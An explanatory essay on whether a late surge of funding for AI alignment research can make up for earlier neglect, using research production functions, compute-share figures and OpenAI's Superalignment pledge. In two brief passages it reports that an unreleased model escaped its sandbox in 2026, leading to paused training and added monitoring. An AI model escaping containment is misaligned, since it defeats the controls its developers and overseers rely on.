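# Can late investment in AI alignment research make up for earlier neglect?

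## What underinvestment and catching up mean

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment research is work on that problem, including checking whether a given system pursues those goals. One branch trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Another, interpretability, studies what happens inside a model while it computes. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever goals they pursue. The same companies often do both kinds of research on the same chips.

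Alignment research was a very small field until about 2020 and has grown quickly since. Many people who work in it think it should have grown sooner, and there have been several calls for a large and fairly sudden increase in investment. Whether such an increase could make up for earlier neglect depends partly on facts about research and AI, and partly on what "make up for" means.

### Spending is a flow, knowledge is a stock

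Money, staff and computing power ("compute") go into safety research year by year and produce safety knowledge, the accumulated methods and findings that lower the danger from AI systems. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model on the difference between these yearly inputs and the accumulated knowledge. In the model, a laboratory divides its chips among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Compute used for safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which lowers the hazard in every later month. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A laboratory that doubles its safety budget today therefore starts adding to its safety knowledge faster, but does not immediately double that knowledge.

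A simple way to write this is

$$S(T) = \int_0^T g(e(t), t)\,dt$$

where $e(t)$ is the effort at time $t$, $S(T)$ is the safety knowledge in hand at time $T$, and $g$ is the amount of knowledge that a given effort yields at a given date. If $g$ were proportional to effort and the same in every year, only the total would matter, and late money would be as good as early money.

Suppose one field employs 100 researchers for ten years. That makes 1,000 person-years, where a person-year is one researcher's work for one year. A second field employs 20 people for eight years and then 420 people for two, which also makes 1,000. The two fields end with the same knowledge only if 420 people working at once are as productive per person as 100. They may be less productive, because output per researcher can fall when more people work on a problem at the same time, an effect known as crowding. Extra people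 can speed up parallel work by dividing it among themselves, but some of the work may be serial, meaning that its steps must follow one another, so adding people does not shorten it.

### Three standards of compensation

Catching up always refers to a date. The deadline is the date after which further safety knowledge comes too late to prevent a given harm, and different harms can have different deadlines. Given a deadline, late investment could "compensate" for earlier neglect in any of these senses:

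1. Equal knowledge: by the deadline, safety knowledge is at least as great as steady effort would have made it.
2. Equal risk: at the deadline, the hazard is no higher than steady effort would have made it.
3. Equal harm: the total harm, counting everything that happened during the neglect, is no greater than under steady effort.

Equal knowledge does not guarantee equal risk. Risk also depends on which systems companies have built by then and whether they use what researchers have found. If developers settled on designs that are hard to inspect during the years of underinvestment, the same findings may improve safety less. This is an example of path dependence, in which the order and timing of earlier choices, as well as present conditions, affect what is possible or easy now.

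Developers can also reach the same level of risk with less alignment knowledge if they accept other burdens, such as delays or extra computing. Pausing training and monitoring models can both lower risk without adding to that knowledge. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company's new monitoring also requires more computing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

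Equal harm is the most demanding of the three because it includes the risk faced before the late effort succeeds. To use invented numbers again, two histories could both end with a hazard of 0.1% per month, though the hazard was 0.1% throughout the preceding eight years in the first and 0.3% until the very end in the second. The chance of a catastrophe during those eight years is about 9% in the first history and about 25% in the second. The late effort achieved equal risk, but people in the second history had already faced nearly three times the danger. If a catastrophe was irreversible, meaning that nobody could realistically undo it, lowering the hazard afterwards does not remedy it.

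The gap between these standards depends on how dangerous AI was during the neglect. Gan assumes that the hazard rises with capability, because a more capable model is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. On that assumption, underfunding research while AI systems were weak did little direct harm, and almost all of the loss was knowledge that researchers did not gain. Underfunding it while systems are strong, if it does any harm, leads directly to deaths or loss of control.

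### How much the field has had

Most available figures are for "AI safety", which is broader than alignment. It can also include defences against misuse and tests of whether a model can help make a weapon.

Counts of published papers give the longest data series. Semafor reported a finding by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that safety made up only 2% of AI research. The observatory's later tally of English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 lists 11,829 with at least one American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The definition of safety behind the tally must be broad, because that is a large number for a supposedly neglected subject, and Robert Bosch, a maker of car parts and appliances, has more articles on the list than the chip designer Nvidia.

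A narrower count gives a much smaller but fast-growing field. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences, 9 of 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 (0.3%) dealt with AI safety. The share was 1.5% in 2023, 6.1% in 2025 and, before NeurIPS had met, 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. These figures come from a language model that classified all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract, and safety is hard to separate from neighbouring subjects such as fairness or reliability. The count omits workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much of the field publishes. It also weights every paper equally, however little it bears on serious risk. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are on interpretability, while only 34 concern scheming and deception by AI systems and 9 concern control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned.

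Headcounts are less dramatic. A 2022 estimate put about 300 full-time researchers in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. By 2025 the same method gave about 600 and 500. The estimator listed the known organisations (70 on the technical side), looked at their staff pages and published work, and guessed how many people at each worked on safety full time. The result leaves out university researchers and laboratory staff who do safety work some of the time, and successive revisions have raised the figures for past years. The figures for the early years may instead be too high, because the newer model assumes each organisation has had its present size since it was founded. It puts about 50 people in the field in 2015, but one researcher who was around at the time remembers at most 30.

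On the technical side, these headcounts fit a trend of 21% growth a year. If that is roughly right, full-time work on technical AI safety has added up to something like 3,000 to 3,500 person-years, half of them in roughly the last three and a half years. The conference share rose far faster than the headcount because most of the new papers come from outside the dedicated field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 checkable papers in 2026.

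Money is harder to trace than people. In the conference papers, 120 acknowledgements credit Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, and 10 credit the next most frequent donor, the Long-Term Future Fund. This suggests that the field relies heavily on one private source. But acknowledgements do not show how large the grants were, and they omit the salaries that companies and government institutes pay their own staff.

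Compute matters because many alignment experiments consist of training or running large models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The remainder includes an unknown amount for safety work.

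Anthropic has since gone further. In September 2026 it published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with a snapshot of its own compute allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and that research led by AI systems took about 12%. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* has it differently, with between 6% and 12% of computing resources going to "safety monitoring". The 6% is the safer figure to use, since EconoTimes attaches the 12% to another activity. It is still one company's estimate of its own conduct in one week, and a share of research compute is larger than the same chips would be as a share of all compute, customers included. (Gan's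 model gives safety 5% of all compute, but that is an assumption in a scenario and no measurement.)

Better figures would need an agreed line between safety and capability work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload with its chip-hours, sort the log into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. They think extra auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, the error would be about as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reports.

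### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI once promised much more than 6%. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) presented a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve within four years the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments with little human help, and then to run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

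OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not of what it would own later. If a company's compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the 2026 amount. The wording left the schedule open. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The last schedule would have kept the promise through late investment after earlier neglect.

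The team did not last long enough to find out. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had both resigned and when about 25 people remained. Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources agreed that the team never received close to 20%, and said the company's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

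That summer five US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, what steps it was taking to dedicate the 20% or, failing that, what the real percentage was. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI said it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for "safety-related research" over multiple years. This promise was broader than the original. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current products safe, but under the later wording those efforts could count towards the 20%.

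According to Tech Brew's summary, a 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that the team had received around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Both accounts rely largely on insiders, some of whom had fallen out with the company, but they agree with each other and with what Leike said under his own name. The four years run until July 2027, so on the most literal reading OpenAI could still provide the compute, though not to the team it had in mind.

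The 20% overhead that OpenAI reported in August 2026 is compute used to monitor models as they work, and it is unrelated to this pledge despite the matching number.

### Why "underinvestment" is a disputed word

People underinvested in a given year if one more person-year of research would have been worth more than it cost, including the cost of not saving the money for later. None of the figures above proves that they did, because problems differ widely in how many people they need. The Apollo programme took some 400,000 people, while Newton worked out universal gravitation more or less alone.

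Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and 6% is far below that. But their target reflects a judgement about how much useful research the money could fund. Someone who thinks early alignment research was worth little, because the systems it concerned did not exist yet, can accept all the figures above and still deny that there was any neglect to make up for.

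In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it was optimistic partly because researchers could now use existing models to study many alignment problems by experiment. If so, a tiny field in 2015 may have been reasonable, and the complaint of underinvestment is strong only from the early 2020s, when the experiments were possible and companies had the chips to run them. The 1% or 2% that the Superalignment team reportedly got is then stronger evidence of underinvestment than the field's having only 30 people in 2015.

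People also disagree about what counts as alignment research. OpenAI's announcement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, among its alignment techniques. The same technique makes chatbots more useful and easier to sell. Gan points out that legitimate safety research can advance capability, which makes the two hard to tell apart from outside. Counting all such work as alignment makes the field look much better funded than counting only work on systems that might deceive or overpower their developers.

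Whether catching up works depends on how steeply crowding cuts output, how much of the remaining work must be done in sequence, and how quickly the field can add capable researchers or have AI systems do their work. Studying better models later may offset some of the losses from delay. But some of what happened in the meantime, such as a design choice that everyone now depends on or a harm already done, may be impossible to reverse with any amount of later funding.

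## How research effort adds up when it is delayed

Economists who study long-run growth have a standard formula for how research turns effort into knowledge, and it gives crowding a precise meaning. They call it the research production function:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of knowledge, so the left side is the new knowledge produced per year. $L$ is the number of researchers, and the constant $\delta$ sets the general productivity of research.

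The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures crowding, which economists call "stepping on toes". If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41% more, perhaps because several teams pursue the same result.

The exponent $\phi$ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new research. When $\phi$ is positive, earlier findings make further findings easier. When it is negative, further findings take more effort because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Economists call this "fishing out".

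### Why building on earlier results does not favour early work

A natural argument for starting early is that research is cumulative. A finding from the first year can help everyone who works in the following nineteen, so early work ought to be worth more. In this function the argument fails. Collecting the $A$ terms on one side and integrating up to the deadline $T$ gives, for any constant $\phi$ below 1,

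$$A(T)^{1-\phi} = A(0)^{1-\phi} + (1-\phi)\,\delta \int_0^T L(t)^{\lambda}\,dt$$

A field's history affects its final level of knowledge only through the integral, which adds up $L^{\lambda}$ over the years. Two fields that start with the same knowledge and have the same sum end with the same knowledge, whatever the order of their busy and quiet years.

Suppose $\phi$ is 0.5 and a field starts with 1 unit of knowledge. A given amount of effort then adds the same amount to the square root of knowledge whenever it is made. Suppose a small programme adds 1 to the square root and a large one adds 3. Knowledge rises from 1 to 4 and then to 25 if the small programme goes first, and from 1 to 16 and then to 25 if the large one does. Each programme produces 6 more units by going second than by going first, so the order doesn't affect the total.

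*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) has a version of the function with an extra term for AI's contribution. The paper shows that when research input is constant, knowledge eventually grows in proportion to $t^{1/(1-\phi)}$. With $\phi$ at 0.5, twenty years of steady work would yield about four times as much knowledge as ten. This gain doesn't depend on starting early, because a field that packed the same sum of $L^{\lambda}$ into the last few years would end up with the same amount of knowledge.

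The result can hold even if the exponent varies. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) argue that returns in knowledge production may alternate between increasing and decreasing. If returns change because the field has reached a certain level of knowledge, the result still holds, since an early and a late programme pass through the same levels. It fails if productivity depends on the date, for example because better AI models to study arrive from outside the field. Later work can then be worth more.

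The result also concerns only equal knowledge at the deadline. In the example, the field that ran its large programme first had 16 units at the halfway point, and the other field had 4. That difference matters under the standard of equal harm, because people face the danger before the deadline too.

### Twenty years of work in five

Crowding does make delay expensive. A field of 100 researchers that works for 20 years uses 2,000 person-years. Suppose a second field does nothing for 15 years and then tries to match it in the last five. It needs a headcount $L$ such that

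$$5\,L^{\lambda} = 20 \times 100^{\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = 100 \times 4^{1/\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the second field needs 400 people, or 2,000 person-years, the same total as the steady field. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, it needs about 635 people, or about 3,175 person-years. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, it needs 1,600 people, or 8,000 person-years, four times what the steady field used.

Less extreme delays reduce the sum by less. In the previous section's example, one field has a steady 100 people, and the other has 20 for eight years and then 420 for two. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the late field reaches 83% of the steady field's sum and would have needed about 590 people in the last two years to match it. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, it reaches 77% and would have needed about 1,030.

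Gradual growth lowers the sum only slightly. Suppose one field grows by 21% a year for ten years, about the rate of the headcounts for technical AI safety, and another spreads the same person-years evenly. The growing field's sum is about 3% lower if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and about 4% lower if $\lambda$ is 0.5. If alignment research is behind where it should be, the main reason is the person-years that nobody worked, and the ordinary growth of the field explains little of the gap. Crowding becomes a serious problem when a funder tries to supply all the missing person-years at once.

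The value of $\phi$ does not affect how many people a late field needs to catch up, but it does affect how much less knowledge the field ends with if it falls short. Suppose a field reaches only half of the steady field's sum, and both started with almost no knowledge. The late field ends with a quarter of the steady field's knowledge if $\phi$ is 0.5, half if $\phi$ is 0, and about 80% if $\phi$ is −2. The gap is smallest at −2 because the steady field spent much of its extra effort on discoveries that were hard to make.

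Gan's model of a laboratory's compute also has diminishing returns. Half of the usual learning about safety continues even if the laboratory dedicates no compute to it, for instance because the laboratory studies the models it has deployed. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore raises learning by only about a fifth.

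Gan applies this to an 18-month period of fast AI progress. If the laboratory gives safety no compute for the first nine months, it must give safety 20% for the last nine to end with the same knowledge as a steady 5% would have produced. Since compute doubles every six months in the scenario, the delayed effort uses about three times as many chip-hours as the steady course. Halfway through the period, the laboratory's hazard would also have been about 47% higher. Gan's general point is that knowledge gained early protects against more of the hazard still to come. The numbers depend on assumed returns and one group's judgements about risk, and nobody has measured returns to safety compute in this way.

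### How strong crowding is

Most of the evidence on $\lambda$ and $\phi$ comes from whole economies over many decades, and it says more about $\phi$ than about $\lambda$.

In some influential growth models of the early 1990s, $\phi$ was exactly 1, which implies that the growth rate rises with the number of researchers. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this prediction. American income per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994, according to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002). Research effort had risen greatly by the later period, yet growth was only slightly faster. This is good evidence that $\phi$ is below 1, at least for an economy as a whole.

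In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues also looked at particular industries, products and firms. Almost everywhere, they found research effort rising and output per researcher falling sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

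The 18-fold fall in productivity combines the effects of crowding and harder problems, and only crowding penalises delay. A field meets the harder problems at the same level of knowledge whenever it gets there. If $\lambda$ is 1, harder problems account for the whole fall. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, crowding accounts for a factor of about 4.2 and harder problems for another 4.2. The chip figures are compatible with both values, so they aren't strong evidence against adding people late.

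Growth figures for the whole economy have the same defect. When research effort and knowledge both grow at steady rates, the function implies

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda\, g_L}{1-\phi}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of knowledge and $g_L$ that of research effort. The data can reveal the ratio of $\lambda$ to $1-\phi$ but cannot separate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two pairs of values for the period from 1930 to 2015, when research effort grew by about 4.3% a year. With $\lambda$ at 1, $1-\phi$ comes to 3.1, so $\phi$ is −2.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, $1-\phi$ is 2.4 and $\phi$ is −1.4. The first pair implies that technology improves by 1.39% a year and the second by 1.34%, a difference far too small to settle the matter.

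The value of 0.75 is an assumption that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts from Bloom and colleagues. The worked example's figure of 635 researchers depends on this common convention, so it deserves no more weight than the convention does.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version with no fishing out, in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. When that number is already large, its logarithm changes slowly, so this version can also produce fairly steady growth. In the worked example, however, it would require 100 million researchers in the last five years. That figure is not a credible estimate, since it depends on counting effort in single researchers, but it shows how badly extrapolating from slow historical growth can go wrong when research is suddenly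 compressed fourfold.

Critics have also questioned what the studies measure. Bloom and colleagues compare the number of researchers with percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on their work, agrees that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure but questions why it should be the benchmark. The decline in research productivity is smaller if one counts equal additions to knowledge instead of equal percentages. The title of a Census working paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, suggests another possibility, that researchers find ideas as easily as before but each idea adds less to growth.

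Estimates for AI research are newer and no better at isolating crowding. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimates a production function for deep learning from the performance of models, the compute used and the skills of the scientists. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses compute and the number of people employed in occupations relevant to AI research. Both include compute because a researcher with more chips can run more experiments. If headcount grows and compute does not, each person has fewer chips, and the resulting fall in output per person looks like crowding in an estimate of $\lambda$, even if nobody duplicates anyone's work.

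*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the link from AI capability to research effort as the hardest of its three main quantities to measure. It derives a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for one parameter, which describes how much a more capable model adds to research compared with running more copies. It notes that this estimate is out of date and comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

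Indirect evidence also suggests that AI research has become harder to enter. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Harrison, 2024) examined papers from 12 long-standing AI journals and prominent preprints from 1983 to 2023. The average numbers of citations and co-authors per paper both rose, as they have in mathematics and economics. Harrison takes this as a sign that researchers must learn more before they can contribute. Easier literature searches and larger laboratories could also have caused these increases.

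None of these studies estimates $\lambda$ for alignment research, and the field may be too small for any single value to fit. Thirty people scattered over several institutions may produce less per head than 300 who can check each other's work. In that case $\lambda$ would be above 1 at first, and concentrating effort would produce more research from the same total labor. Crowding would become a problem only later, when good research questions or experienced supervisors ran short.

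### What haste costs in development projects

The same idea appears in research on business strategy. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) asked why a rich latecomer cannot just buy the position of an established firm. Part of their answer is that some assets, such as a reputation or a capacity for research, have to be built up over time, and building them quickly is wasteful. They call this "time compression diseconomies". In research and development, it means that spending a given amount each year adds more to a firm's know-how than spending twice as much each year for half as long. They compare this to an MBA student, who cannot learn as much in one year as in two, even with double the other inputs.

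This happens in the production function when $\lambda$ is below 1. Halving the time and doubling the staff leaves 84% of the original sum if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and 71% if it is 0.5. Matching the original sum takes 26% more person-years in the first case and twice as many in the second. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* presents a formal model in which faster development costs more because effort has diminishing returns.

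Studies of how cost rises when firms hurry could therefore give a direct estimate of $\lambda$. Dierickx and Cool cite Scherer (1967) and Mansfield (1968) as evidence that haste raises costs, and they conclude that crash programmes are typically less effective than slower ones with smaller yearly budgets, but they don't say how large the effect is. Even a precise figure would need careful interpretation, because firms do not choose at random which projects to hurry. If they hurry the ones that are in trouble, haste will look more expensive than it is. A development project also has a fixed goal and one management, whereas an alignment researcher who joins a growing field can pick a neglected question and avoid duplicating others' work.

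Dierickx and Cool add that firms with a large stock of know-how are often better placed to extend it, so a firm that starts from a low level may struggle to catch up. This need not contradict the result that order does not matter, because the established firm also started from a low level, and the latecomer needs to invest no more in total than that firm did. Their argument is stronger when the leader keeps advancing, or when a project yields nothing until it reaches a critical mass. They also stress that many assets do not have these properties.

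### Knowledge that goes out of date

Dierickx and Cool compare a firm's know-how to water in a leaky bathtub, because technical change makes old know-how obsolete. This obsolescence favours late work, since know-how gained near the deadline has less time to become outdated.

The table repeats the 20-year example, but with knowledge losing value continuously at the stated yearly rate. It assumes that $\phi$ is 0. Each cell gives the number of researchers needed for the last five years, with the person-years in brackets. The steady field always uses 2,000 person-years.

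| Crowding | No loss | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 400 (2,000) | 286 (1,429) | 220 (1,099) |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 635 (3,175) | 406 (2,028) | 286 (1,429) |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1,600 (8,000) | 817 (4,083) | 483 (2,415) |

With moderate crowding and a loss of 5% a year, the late field needs almost exactly as many person-years as the steady one. With a loss of 10% a year, it needs fewer. The rate of loss therefore matters about as much as the strength of crowding, and neither has been measured well for alignment research.

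The rate at which research loses value probably varies widely within the field. A method for inspecting one model design loses most of its value if developers abandon that design, while a mathematical result or a well-tested way of running evaluations may stay useful for decades. Gan's main calculations assume no loss, though in some variants knowledge decays or becomes less useful for more capable models.

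*The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles published between 1950 and 2020 into 90 topics. A topic's share of publications tended to rise, peak and then gradually decline, while the output of the whole field kept growing. Economists may have settled a shrinking topic's main questions and put the answers into textbooks, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the topic has lost its value. The pattern suggests that a single $\phi$ for a whole field averages over young topics with many open questions and old ones with few.

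### What the function leaves out

The function sets no minimum time for any piece of research. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, it implies that about 14 million researchers could do the 20-year programme in a day. In practice, a training run or a long-term study takes a certain time however many people work on it, so as the schedule gets shorter, crowding should reduce output much more sharply than any constant $\lambda$ allows.

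The formula also assumes that a funder can set the number of researchers at will. A field that goes from nobody to 635 people overnight has no experienced staff to train them, and its first years may yield much less than the formula predicts. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) simulates the cost of haste, varying productivity and two factors the formula leaves out: the cycle time of the work and the limit on how much new effort an organisation can absorb.

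Both omissions make late investment look better than it is. Keeping $\delta$ constant makes it look worse, because it means that a researcher in the last year has the same instruments and the same AI models to study as one in the first.

Chance is missing as well. Dierickx and Cool describe drug development as closer to playing slot machines, where most projects fail and a few succeed spectacularly. If alignment research is like that, many teams trying different approaches at once may find a good one sooner, and some apparent duplication is worthwhile. A late programme can make as many attempts as a steady one, but it has less time to learn from failures before choosing what to try next.

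## Why work done later can be worth more

The calculations so far treat researchers as equally productive in the first year and the last. Many people in the field doubt this, because they expect someone who can study a dangerous AI system, or a similar one, to achieve much more than someone who must guess years ahead what it will look like. If they are right, investing late is less of a disadvantage than it appeared in the previous section, and a field funded late may even need less total labour than one funded steadily.

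### What to do early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord bases the case for waiting on what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find out afterwards that AI was not the main danger, or that self-improvement was not the important part of it. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, and better tools might have made it easier later.

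Some kinds of work are still worth more when done early. Course setting means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means making lasting gains in skill, organisation or influence. A degree, for example, is more useful at the start of a career than near its end. Growth is work that brings in more money or people. Ord thinks an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although growth levels off once the most easily interested people have joined. He adds that serial work needs an early start, but he is less certain of this than of the rest.

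He finds it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and equally plausible that early work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. Both figures are one philosopher's guesses, and he presents them as guesses. If both are comparisons with later research, the value of an hour of early work could vary a hundredfold depending on its use.

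Ord cites a survey of 174 experts in which the median respondent gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. The median date among leading AI researchers was 2050. Because these dates were far off, he recommended about a decade of growth and course setting, and more direct research on specific risks after that. On this schedule, the small amount of alignment research before 2024 was not in itself a mistake. The harmful kind of neglect would have been failing to build up a field that could do the research when it was needed.

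The two are hard to separate in practice. Ord accepts that some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect for the subject, and to give a movement something concrete to raise money for. A funder who put off all direct research until 2024 might have found few people ready to do it.

### When productivity rises every year

The production function can include this effect if the constant $\delta$, the general productivity of research, grows at a continuous rate $g$. A field's final level of knowledge then depends on

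$$\int_0^T e^{gt}\,L(t)^{\lambda}\,dt$$

In the earlier example, one field has 100 researchers for 20 years and another does nothing until the last five. To catch up, the late field needs

$$L = 100\left(\frac{e^{20g}-1}{e^{20g}-e^{15g}}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

If productivity grows by 20% a year, the expression in brackets is about 1.55. The late field then needs about 155 researchers if $\lambda$ is 1, 180 if it is 0.75 and 241 if it is 0.5. Over five years, that is roughly 780, 900 and 1,210 person-years, compared with 2,000 for the steady field. Without productivity growth, the late field needed between 2,000 and 8,000. Growth leaves the late field much less to make up because the steady field's last five years now supply 64% of its sum.

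A rate of 20% is demanding, since productivity would have to double every three and a half years. A researcher at the end of the period would achieve about 55 times as much as one at the start. The gains would also have to come from outside the field. Gains from alignment researchers' own earlier findings are already included in $\phi$, and a field that skipped the early work would not have them. Better models to study, cheaper compute and better programming tools count, because capability researchers and chip makers supply them whether or not anyone works on alignment.

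The gains would also have to reach most of the work. Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code and half choosing questions and interpreting results. A tool that made the coding instantaneous would only double the researcher's output. The share of research that AI systems already do is a poor guide to how much they speed it up. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that having AI systems changes what work a company chooses to do.

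Ord's guess implies slower growth than 20% a year, because a tenfold rise over the 25 to 35 years he had in mind works out to 7% to 9% a year. In the example, the late field uses fewer person-years than the steady one if productivity grows faster than about 5% a year with $\lambda$ at 0.75, or about 12% with $\lambda$ at 0.5. Waiting would therefore save labour if crowding is moderate but not if it is strong, unless Ord meant much less than a tenth when he wrote "less than a tenth".

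Productivity may also have risen in a jump instead of smoothly. Suppose it is constant for ten years, rises tenfold when the first models worth studying appear, and stays at that level for the next ten. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a field that starts right after the jump can match the steady field with 121 researchers, or 1,210 person-years, which is less labour than the steady field uses. If it waits another five years, it needs 484 researchers and 2,420 person-years, twice the labour of starting right after the jump.

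This may be closer to what happened in alignment. In 2023 OpenAI described experiments on existing models as a new opportunity, which suggests the jump was recent. Neglect since the jump would then have set alignment back more than earlier neglect did, even though the field was smaller before.

### If the danger comes early

All of this assumes that people know the deadline. Suppose productivity grows by 20% a year, and the late field plans for a deadline in year 20 and hires just enough researchers to catch up with the steady field by then. If the deadline turns out to be year 18, the late field will have only 72% of the steady field's sum, and if it is year 15, the late field will have nothing.

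In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) treated uncertainty about when AI will arrive as the main argument against waiting. He argued that many people would be able to prepare for AI that comes late, but only those already working on the problem could prepare for AI that comes soon. Less total work would go into preparing for AI that comes soon, so with diminishing returns each extra hour of that work should achieve more.

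His first model compares work on AI that arrives within 20 years, which he labels $S$, with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away, labelled $L$. (This $L$ has nothing to do with the number of researchers.) He assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. An extra unit of work is then worth less in proportion to the total. The ratio of the two values is

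$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of facing the problem, $n$ is how relevant present work on it will turn out to be, and $r$ is the total work it will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so extra work on the early case came out about three times as valuable, although the researchers thought the early case much less likely.

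The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1% to the work done so far on a problem also adds 1% to the total done by the deadline, whenever that is. The calculation therefore uses totals of past work instead of future work. With a median ratio of 3, the result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and was hesitant to take their output at face value. The estimates varied widely, with those for the ratio of future work ranging from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 using the lowest figure for every term and about 150 using the highest. The medians still support the modest conclusion that the early case deserved serious work even from people who thought it improbable.

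He suspected that too little work would go into preparing for AI that arrives soon. If researchers give that a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, their work will usually look foolish afterwards, and few people want to spend twenty years on something like that.

His early period runs until 2035. An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox by August 2026, so at least some of the dangers arrived well before that period ended, even if the model was not the human-level AI he had in mind. People who had planned only for the 2040s would have been unprepared.

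Some effort should still go to later scenarios. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some of this work would suffer if it were postponed. Building a strong AI safety community in China, for example, will probably take a long time, so it has to begin long before it is useful. The choice is also less stark than in the models, because researchers who prepare for an early danger can turn to other problems if it does not come.

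### What became of the early research

If early research were worth a tenth as much as later work, little alignment research from before 2020 should matter to today's leading systems. Developers disclose only part of how they train and test their models, so the evidence for this is mainly a few well-known cases.

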